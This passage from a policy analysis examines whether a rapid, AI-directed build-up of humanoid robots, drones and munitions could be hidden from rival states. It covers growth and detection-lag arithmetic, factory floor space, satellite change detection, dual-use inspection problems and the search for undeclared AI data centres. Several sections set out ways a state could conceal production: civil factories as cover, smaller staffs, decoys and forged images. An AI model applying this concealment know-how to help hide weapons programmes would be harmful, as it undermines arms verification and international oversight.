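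Binder's Part 3 arrives at doubling times of four to eight months by letting the machine economy change its methods. It could do without offices, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to older processes that used more labour and less machinery. At these speeds, construction delays hurt more. If an economy would grow at a rate *r* without delays, and new capital takes a time *τ* to start work, its actual growth rate *g* satisfies

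*g* = *r* × e^(−*gτ*)

A six-month delay lengthens an economy's doubling time from 14 months to about 18. If the economy would otherwise double in about four months, the delay lengthens that to about seven, an increase of roughly three-quarters.

### Objections to yearly doubling

Most economists who have modelled full automation, including Trammell and Korinek in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), accept that it would raise growth sharply. The main dispute is whether automation will be full. Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which every task is essential, so even if output of some tasks is unlimited, the others limit total output. For example, if machines can make any number of robot frames but people still have to test the gears, robot production can grow only as fast as gear testing.

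Binder replies that workers replaced by machines could take over the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. This works for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but much less well for tasks like repairing chip-making equipment, which a former shop assistant might need years to learn.

The calculation also assumes AI that can do any remote job and control machinery as well as a person can. Binder says current systems are not close to this. Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is, as one reader remarked when reposting a podcast interview with him (Moorhouse, 2026).

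Until robots can do everything, they may speed up growth without being able to sustain it on their own. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) uses a reproduction number for the robots' own production system. The robot population can sustain itself only if this number is above 1, and even then it may level off. Below 1, robots can help build other robots, but their numbers still depend on factories that people run. Today's humanoids are far below 1, so Epoch's baseline is a better guide to the next few years than Binder's doubling times, unless AI improves very quickly.

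Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy that makes everything it needs. But it depends on Chinese robot parts, and his tables do not include the time needed to replace them with domestic ones. His results do not depend heavily on the choice of country. A coarser calculation for 18 rich countries, leaving out two with unreliable data, gives an average doubling time of 1.3 years with free labour.

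*Toward deep automation*, from Eric Drexler's newsletter, argues that using machines to make machines need not require many humanoid robots. Fixed arms, self-driving diggers and specialised machines could do much of the work, so an observer who counted only humanoids could miss most of the expansion.

### How much floor space the robots would need

Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory can make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year. They base this on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory that the American firm Agility Robotics aims to use to make 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume that it will reach 60 percent of that target, or 6,000 a year. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, so the estimate is plausible for a mature plant.

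At this density, 100,000 humanoids a year would need about 1.1 million square feet (100,000 square metres), about a third of the combined area of the halls and warehouses at Yelabuga whose sizes are known. Ten million a year would need about 110 million square feet, more than five times the 21 million that CNN found China had added at missile plants and bases in almost six years. The smaller programme could fit into one large converted car plant, while the larger would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and, if people built them, 40,000 construction workers. Neither floor-space estimate includes the plants that make reducers, motors and steel.

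An analyst who used this density of 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year to estimate RoboFab's current output would get about 13 to 42 times the true figure, because the factory now makes only 150 to 500 humanoids a year. At RoboFab's current output per square foot, making 100,000 humanoids a year would take 14 to 47 million square feet.

Long-range attack drones seem to need more room than humanoids. Yelabuga reportedly makes 5,500 drones a month, according to CSIS, which would be about 0.02 a year per square foot of its known halls and warehouses. At that rate, making a million drones a year would take about 53 million square feet. This is probably an overestimate for a mature industry, since warehouses take up part of the space and Yelabuga's output has grown much faster than its buildings. Small quadcopters would need far less space.

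### What a detection lag does to an estimate

Suppose output is *N* when an observer counts it correctly, and that it doubles every *D* months. After *L* months there have been *L*/*D* doublings, so output is *N* × 2^(*L*/*D*). If the count reaches a government only then, and nobody updates it, it is too low by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

If output doubles every year, it grows by a factor of 2^(9/12), or about 1.7, during a nine-month lag. If it doubles every three months, it grows by a factor of 2^(9/3), or 8. The corresponding estimate ratios are 0.59 and 0.125. The table gives the growth factor for several lags, three of them from earlier cases.

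| Detection lag | Doubling in 24 months | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (Vansittart's informants, 1937) | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 4 months (silos near Hami, 2021) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 9 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 15 months (silos near Yumen, 2020–21) | 1.5 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 32 |

The same factor applies to a stock only if the stock is doubling as fast as output. A country that already has many weapons may double its output several times before its stock doubles once.

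Humanoid robots provide a rough test of the formula. Epoch's figure of 16,000 for 2025 is centred on the middle of that year, nine months before the midpoint of the first half of 2026. With a six-month doubling time, the formula predicts that the annual rate would rise 2.8-fold over those nine months. The rival counts for early 2026, converted to annual rates, are 2.4, 2.75 and 5 times Epoch's figure. Anyone who relied on the 2025 figure in the spring of 2026 therefore underestimated the annual rate by a factor of at least two, even though companies were publishing their sales.

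An observer's lag must be shorter than about 0.58 × *D* to keep the error below 50 percent of the old count. That limit is seven months if output doubles every year, but less than two months if it doubles every three months. At the faster rate, an estimate that takes analysts a month to make and officials another month to approve would already be too old.

An observer can correct an old count by assuming that growth has continued, but the correction is accurate only if the assumed doubling time is right. If the true doubling time is three months and the observer assumes 12, an estimate based on a nine-month-old count will still be too low by a factor of almost five. If growth has stopped, as it had in German aircraft production in 1938, correcting an accurate count produces an overestimate.

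Construction can give a rival some of this time back, because a new factory makes nothing at first. If a Chinese robot plant takes six to nine months to build and a rival recognises it a month after groundbreaking, the rival has five to eight months before production starts. If the rival takes nine months to recognise it, the factory may already be running.

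## Whether an AI-directed build-up could be hidden

Part of an AI-directed build-up might stay hidden if a state made its weapons in factories it already had, because rivals would have no new construction to detect. Automated plants would also employ fewer people who might talk, and their output might grow faster than foreign agencies revise their estimates. But the plants would still need materials, parts and power, and the armed forces would have to test and store what the plants made. AI would also help foreign analysts search images and records for signs of the build-up.

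### Civil factories and civil machines

Civil and military robots may share many parts, including actuators (the motors and gears that move a joint), batteries and sensors, according to *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a 2026 guest commentary for the British defence research institute RUSI. Andreas Urbanski, who wrote it and has worked for Google and for Airbus's defence business, expects most military robots to scout, clear mines and carry supplies. He thinks the ones that fight will be four-legged robots, aircraft and boats rather than humanoids. At an arms fair in Riyadh in February 2026, a Chinese firm with links to the state showed a robot dog carrying four anti-tank missiles.

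A state could convert either its factories or their products to military use. Converting a factory usually takes new tools and months of work, as it did when Ford switched its Louisville plant to electric vehicles. But a state could buy ordinary civil robots and arm them later, or give them new software. The factory would then operate as usual, so satellite images of it would show no change. Evidence of the military purpose would have to come from the weapons, the software or the units that received the robots.

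Some claims about converting civil factories to weapons production are hard to believe. Urbanski cites an estimate that China's civil drone factories could make nearly a billion armed drones a year if ordered to. That is about 60 times as many drones as Epoch AI estimates the whole world made in 2025. If they were quadcopters, they would need nearly four billion motors. Even modest orders can take a long time to fill. By the middle of 2026, manufacturers had delivered fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems the Pentagon had ordered under its drone programme.

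Parts suppliers would often be the first outsiders to notice a large conversion. China makes nearly all the permanent magnets in drone motors and robot joints, and since 2025 it has tightened export controls on the rare earth metals used in them. According to RUSI, the resulting shortages stopped production of Tesla's Optimus robot and nearly stopped some German car production lines. Chinese suppliers could therefore see part of an American or European build-up in their orders. A Chinese build-up would leave much less evidence abroad, because Chinese firms could buy most of the parts at home.

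### Fewer people who might talk

Biopreparat had to deceive thousands of its own employees about their work, but a state that used robots instead would have fewer people to deceive. Suppose that everyone who knows a plant's real purpose has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of telling a foreign government. If these chances are independent, the chance that *n* people all keep quiet for a year is 0.999 to the power of *n*, which is 0.005 percent for 10,000 people, 37 percent for 1,000 and 90 percent for 100. The chances are not independent, since a war or a purge might turn many people against the government at once, but a smaller staff would still help a state keep its secret.

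Automating the assembly line would remove only some of these people. Engineers would still design the weapons, officials would order parts, and soldiers would learn to use what the plant made. Until robots could also build factories, a large expansion would need tens of thousands of construction workers. An automated plant would also keep detailed computer records of its orders, output and faults, which one employee or hacker might copy. Leaked documents exposed the contract and floor plans at Yelabuga.

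AI could make the remaining human sources more valuable. Mulligan (2026) argues this in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, writing as a former CIA case officer, whose job is to recruit and run agents. He expects AI to make good satellite images and intercepted communications cheap enough for many states to have. A state would then gain an advantage mainly from what only people can provide, such as knowledge of what foreign leaders intend. He compares this to betting on horses. Statistical models once made a few gamblers rich, but every serious gambler now uses them, so the advantage increasingly comes from human judgement.

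He also expects AI to fill communications with convincing fakes. If a state generated ten false phone calls for every real one, eavesdroppers might hear them all and still not know which to believe. An agent on the inside could tell them. In an arms build-up, the agent might confirm which production orders were genuine.

But AI would also make agents harder to recruit and trust. Mulligan describes cameras and small drones that could follow suspected intelligence officers everywhere, and software that could search months of recordings for signs of a meeting. Dishonest agents could use language models to invent plausible reports and forge documents to support them. He concedes that, other things being equal, intelligence from human sources as a whole becomes less valuable as fewer people have access to the information. A source inside an automated weapons plant might be worth more than any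 source at an ordinary plant, but a foreign service would have fewer people to approach.

### Searching images and records

Analysts would also have to work faster. American agencies took almost two and a half years to correct their forecast of Soviet bombers. Output that doubled every three months would grow several hundredfold in that time.

AI can already do part of this work. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) describes change-detection software, which compares new images of an area with older ones and marks the differences. Shelby Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images for the American government. She considers the technology mature, but writes that as of January 2026 American analysts still mostly searched images and judged changes by hand.

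Pierson blames institutions for most of the delay. Secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they need to train their software. Analysts answer personally for their judgements, so they hesitate to rely on a program whose mistakes they cannot explain. The government also tends to approve one fixed version of a program, which soon becomes outdated. Pierson thinks China uses such software much more widely than the United States does, even if its individual systems are less sophisticated. Her main example is the South China Sea, where the software tracks ships and new construction, so it offers little evidence of how well China can monitor foreign factories. She is also campaigning for faster adoption, which gives her a reason to stress how far behind the United States is.

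Even very good detection software would raise many false alarms, because weapons plants are rare compared with ordinary factories. If a country had 100,000 factories and 20 of them belonged to a secret programme, software that recognised 95 percent of the secret plants and wrongly marked 1 percent of the others would flag 19 secret plants and about 1,000 ordinary factories, so fewer than 2 percent of the flagged sites would be secret plants.

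A second kind of evidence would shorten the list. Suppose that purchase records look suspicious for 90 percent of the secret plants and 5 percent of the innocent ones, and that within each group the records are unrelated to what the images show. If analysts kept only the sites that looked suspicious in both the images and the records, they would have about 17 real plants and 50 innocent ones. A quarter of the list would then be real, and an agency could study 67 sites closely. AI may therefore help most by comparing many kinds of records, which human analysts would never have time to do. It would help much less if the secret plants also did civil work and bought the same things as the innocent ones.

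### Two questions about a technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use "distinguishability" to mean how easily observers can tell military work from civil work. This is one of the two questions they ask about a technology, and the answer depends on what the technology looks like, whether its military and civil versions share a production process, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly a state could convert the civil version. For instance, warships look very different from cargo ships, but many military drones look just like civil ones.

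Their other question is about what they call integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civil economy use the technology. Integration matters because an inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships may also learn about submarines and commercial designs. The more uses a technology has, the more a state risks revealing by letting inspectors in.

Vaynman and Volpe used these questions to explain why states have managed to limit some of 24 weapons technologies but not others. Agreements are easiest for technologies such as long-range ballistic missiles, which have few uses and are easy to recognise. The military and civil uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but the technology is specialised enough that states have accepted intrusive inspections. Agreements almost always fail when a technology is widely used and its military and civil uses are hard to tell apart.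 Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" and place drones in it.

Allied inspectors in Germany after the First World War had trouble telling civil from military production. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both kinds of goods. The inspectors were told to separate general machinery from machinery meant especially for war material, such as lathes for gun barrels, but many machines could do both jobs. The firm Rheinmetall made artillery under the guise of railway work. In a quick classification outside their main study, Vaynman and Volpe rate industrial manufacturing as highly integrated, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart.

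Their list does not include humanoid robots. The table applies their two questions to humanoids, small drones and munitions, and also lists the evidence that would probably remain if a state used civil production as cover.

| Product | Can observers tell military from civil use? | How widely does the civil economy use it? | Evidence that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Rarely, since the same robot can do both kinds of work | Very little now, but perhaps everywhere later | Orders for key parts, deliveries to military units, exercises |
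| Small drones | Often not until they carry a warhead | Widely | Orders for motors, warhead production, training |
| Munitions | Easily when finished, less easily as steel and chemicals | Hardly at all when finished, but their materials widely | Blast-resistant buildings, storage sites, test firings |

Munitions would be the hardest of these to pass off as civil goods. A state could plausibly claim that a chemical plant makes fertilizer, but a filled artillery shell has no civil use, and safe production requires blast walls and wide spacing between buildings, which satellites can measure. A state that secretly made drones or robots in civil plants would still have to arm many of them, so its ammunition plants might reveal more than its robot factories.

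Humanoid robots may become harder to inspect as they spread. Only 16,000 were made in 2025, so foreign inspectors could visit most of the plants without learning much about the rest of the economy. If robots later did much of the work in factories, ports and army depots, inspectors checking the robots would also see inside those places. By Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning, states would find it easier to agree on inspections now than after a robot boom. But governments have little reason to negotiate over machines that are not yet very useful.

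Better analysis could also make states less willing to accept inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Vaynman and Volpe's ideas to agreements on AI computing. Daley points out that software able to detect a violation can also extract much other information from the same data, especially if an agency combines the data with satellite images, job advertisements and power use. The inspected state must also worry about what better software might find in the data years later. It may therefore share less, which makes its rival more suspicious and eager for more access. Factory inspections could have the same problem, because production records that prove a plant makes civil robots would also show how fast the country could make military ones.

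### The search for undeclared data centres

Researchers who want states to agree on limits for AI have studied how to find undeclared data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, which has located the sites of 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 78 percent, or 15.7 million, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research to trace much of this remainder but leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

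Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a broader search could find more than the 15 percent. The gap between the two percentages still shows how much easier it is to learn who bought something than where it is.

Large data centres are fairly easy to recognise from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) concentrates on those that can draw at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Their main halls can look like warehouses, but they usually have cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation instead of trucks and loading areas around the edges. Smaller data centres may occupy existing buildings and lack such clear signs. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing and AI policy, argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number,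 type or power use of a site's chips. The federation accepts that images do not show the chips, but argues that they are good enough to check construction and estimate capacity roughly.

One program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that level. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites are also harder to pick out because there are more like them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They warn that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state trying to hide its data centres could have undetected sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

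Small data centres matter because they might work together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, which could jointly train a large AI system if methods for training across distant sites keep improving. Each data centre would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide such sites, so they propose tracking chips from the fewer than 20 factories that make them.

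Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also give satellites a minor part, listing satellite images among the less robust methods that could supplement their six main ways of checking compliance. Three of the six depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They also admit that whistleblower programmes may fail if a state needs only a few loyal people to break the rules, a difficulty that automated factories would also create.

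### Where factories differ from data centres

Tracking parts would work less well for robots and drones than for AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and three firms make the special memory they need. Drone frames, batteries and motors come from far more companies, which sell similar parts for toys, power tools and electric bicycles. Magnets come mostly from China, but China is also the country best placed to carry out a robot build-up. The gears in humanoid joints are scarcer than drone parts, so orders for them would be a better guide to a build-up.

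Power use is also a weaker sign of robot and weapons factories than of data centres. A 10-megawatt data centre can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, or 5 kilowatts per square metre. Factories where workers or robots screw parts together need far less. Steelworks and aluminium smelters use enormous amounts of electricity, but they supply the whole economy, so their power use would not show how much metal went into weapons. The AI that managed the factories would need computers too, although a large country could probably run it in existing data centres.

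In other ways, factories are easier to watch than data centres. Twenty data centres could work on the same task without moving anything by road, because they exchange information through cables, but dispersed workshops have to receive parts and send out finished goods. Those goods also accumulate somewhere, unless an army is using them up in a war.

The researchers who search for data centres also have a simpler question to answer, because under the agreements they have in mind, an undeclared site would itself be a violation. A robot factory could operate openly, publish its sales and admit visitors, and a rival that found it still would not know whether the army had ordered a tenth of its robots.

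### Limits on commercial images

Private researchers who check such factories depend on satellite companies, which can withhold images. In 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, Planet delayed the release of images from parts of the Middle East by 14 days. According to Scientific American, satellite companies have no obligation to release their data promptly. Governments can also restrict access. In March 2025, the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to a US system for sharing commercial satellite images.

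A two-week delay can hide the movement of an army but matters little for estimates of production. Even if output doubled every three months, it would grow by only about 11 percent in 14 days. Planet also has competitors, some outside the United States. A longer ban on several companies would be more serious, especially for researchers and small countries without their own satellites. The public would then depend more on what the large powers chose to reveal. Such a ban could also hinder reporting like that of the *New York Times*, which used satellite images during the same war to confirm that an American strike had hit an Iranian elementary school.

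Fake images and decoys could also mislead analysts. AI can alter a real satellite picture or invent one, and armies have long used physical decoys. Russia has painted the outlines of bombers on its runways, and both Russia and Ukraine have put out inflatable or wooden tanks. Analysts can guard against forged pictures by buying images of the same place from different companies, but this doesn't help with decoys, which would appear in every company's images.

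### A million small drones in a year

Suppose a country with a large drone industry secretly makes an extra million small quadcopters for its army in a year. This is about 6 percent of the 16 million drones that the world made in 2025. World output was doubling every 33 months, so ordinary growth would add about 4.6 million drones the following year. The secret programme would be less than a quarter of that increase.

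The factories alone would probably not reveal the programme to a rival. Much of the work could happen in workshops and existing plants, and published counts of robots can differ by far more than 6 percent even when companies sell the robots openly. A million drones, each 30 centimetres across and stacked ten high, would cover about 9,000 square metres, no more than the floor of a large warehouse.

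The rival would have a better chance if it looked for signs that the drones were for military use. If each of the million drones carried one kilogram of explosive, the army would need 1,000 tonnes of it, along with fuses and safe storage for the finished warheads. It would also have to train pilots, or test the software that replaced them, and its soldiers would practise with the drones outdoors. The rival could discover any of these activities through satellite images, intercepted communications or someone who talked.

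Estimating the number of drones would be harder. Orders for four million motors might set an upper limit, but only if analysts knew how many went to civil buyers. Warhead production might be a better measure, because the army would have little reason to make many more warheads than it had drones. A supplier or a procurement official could give a direct figure. Without such sources, a rival might notice exercises with a few thousand drones and not know that another million were in storage.

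Observers would know what the plants made, since quadcopters are their normal product. The quadcopters' purpose would depend on the warheads and the army's plans. Even from a clear military order, observers could not tell whether the government was preparing to attack or had concluded from the war in Ukraine that every army needs drones.

A hidden stock of a million drones could matter a great deal at the start of a war, particularly against an enemy with few defences, but it would not last long without continued production. Estimates of Ukraine's output in 2025 range from about four million drones and other robots, according to RUSI, to nearly five million drones, according to Vision of Humanity. At those rates, Ukraine would have taken 10 to 13 weeks to make a million.

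### Ten million humanoids in a year

Nobody could hide an industry that made ten million humanoids a year. It would be 625 times the size of the industry in 2025, and output would have to double more than nine times to get there. Doubling every six months, that would take more than four and a half years. Even if output doubled every three months, rivals would have well over two years to notice the growth.

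The build-up would leave plenty of evidence. The assembly plants would cover 110 million square feet, and the robots would need about 20 times as many precision gears of each main type as the world now makes in a year. If stored at half a square metre each, the robots would fill 5 million square metres, about half the area of the plants that made them.

Electricity use would be a weak clue, at least in China. If each robot used an average of 300 watts, the fleet would need about 3 gigawatts. China added about 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, according to RUSI, so the robots would need less than 1 percent of one year's expansion. The United States added 51 gigawatts that year, so the same fleet would need about 6 percent of the US expansion.

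A rival could therefore establish that the build-up existed and was making humanoids, but would be less sure how many. Counts of shipments for the first half of 2026 differed by a factor of two. A huge industry would leave better records, but an error of 10 percent would still amount to a million robots. An army could take that many without outsiders noticing a change in the total. Evidence of the transfer would have to come from the army's bases, exercises, repair shops and orders for spare parts, or from people who had seen the plans.

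A rival with good sources might still not know the purpose of the build-up. Most of the robots would presumably do civil work, and the government might not have decided how many to use for military work. If Urbanski is right that humanoids will do little fighting, their main military value would be as labour. They could load ships, repair vehicles and staff ammunition plants, and the same robots might make washing machines one month and missile parts the next. Even with an accurate count of the robots, a rival would have to watch the explosives works, missile halls and army depots to learn what they were doing.
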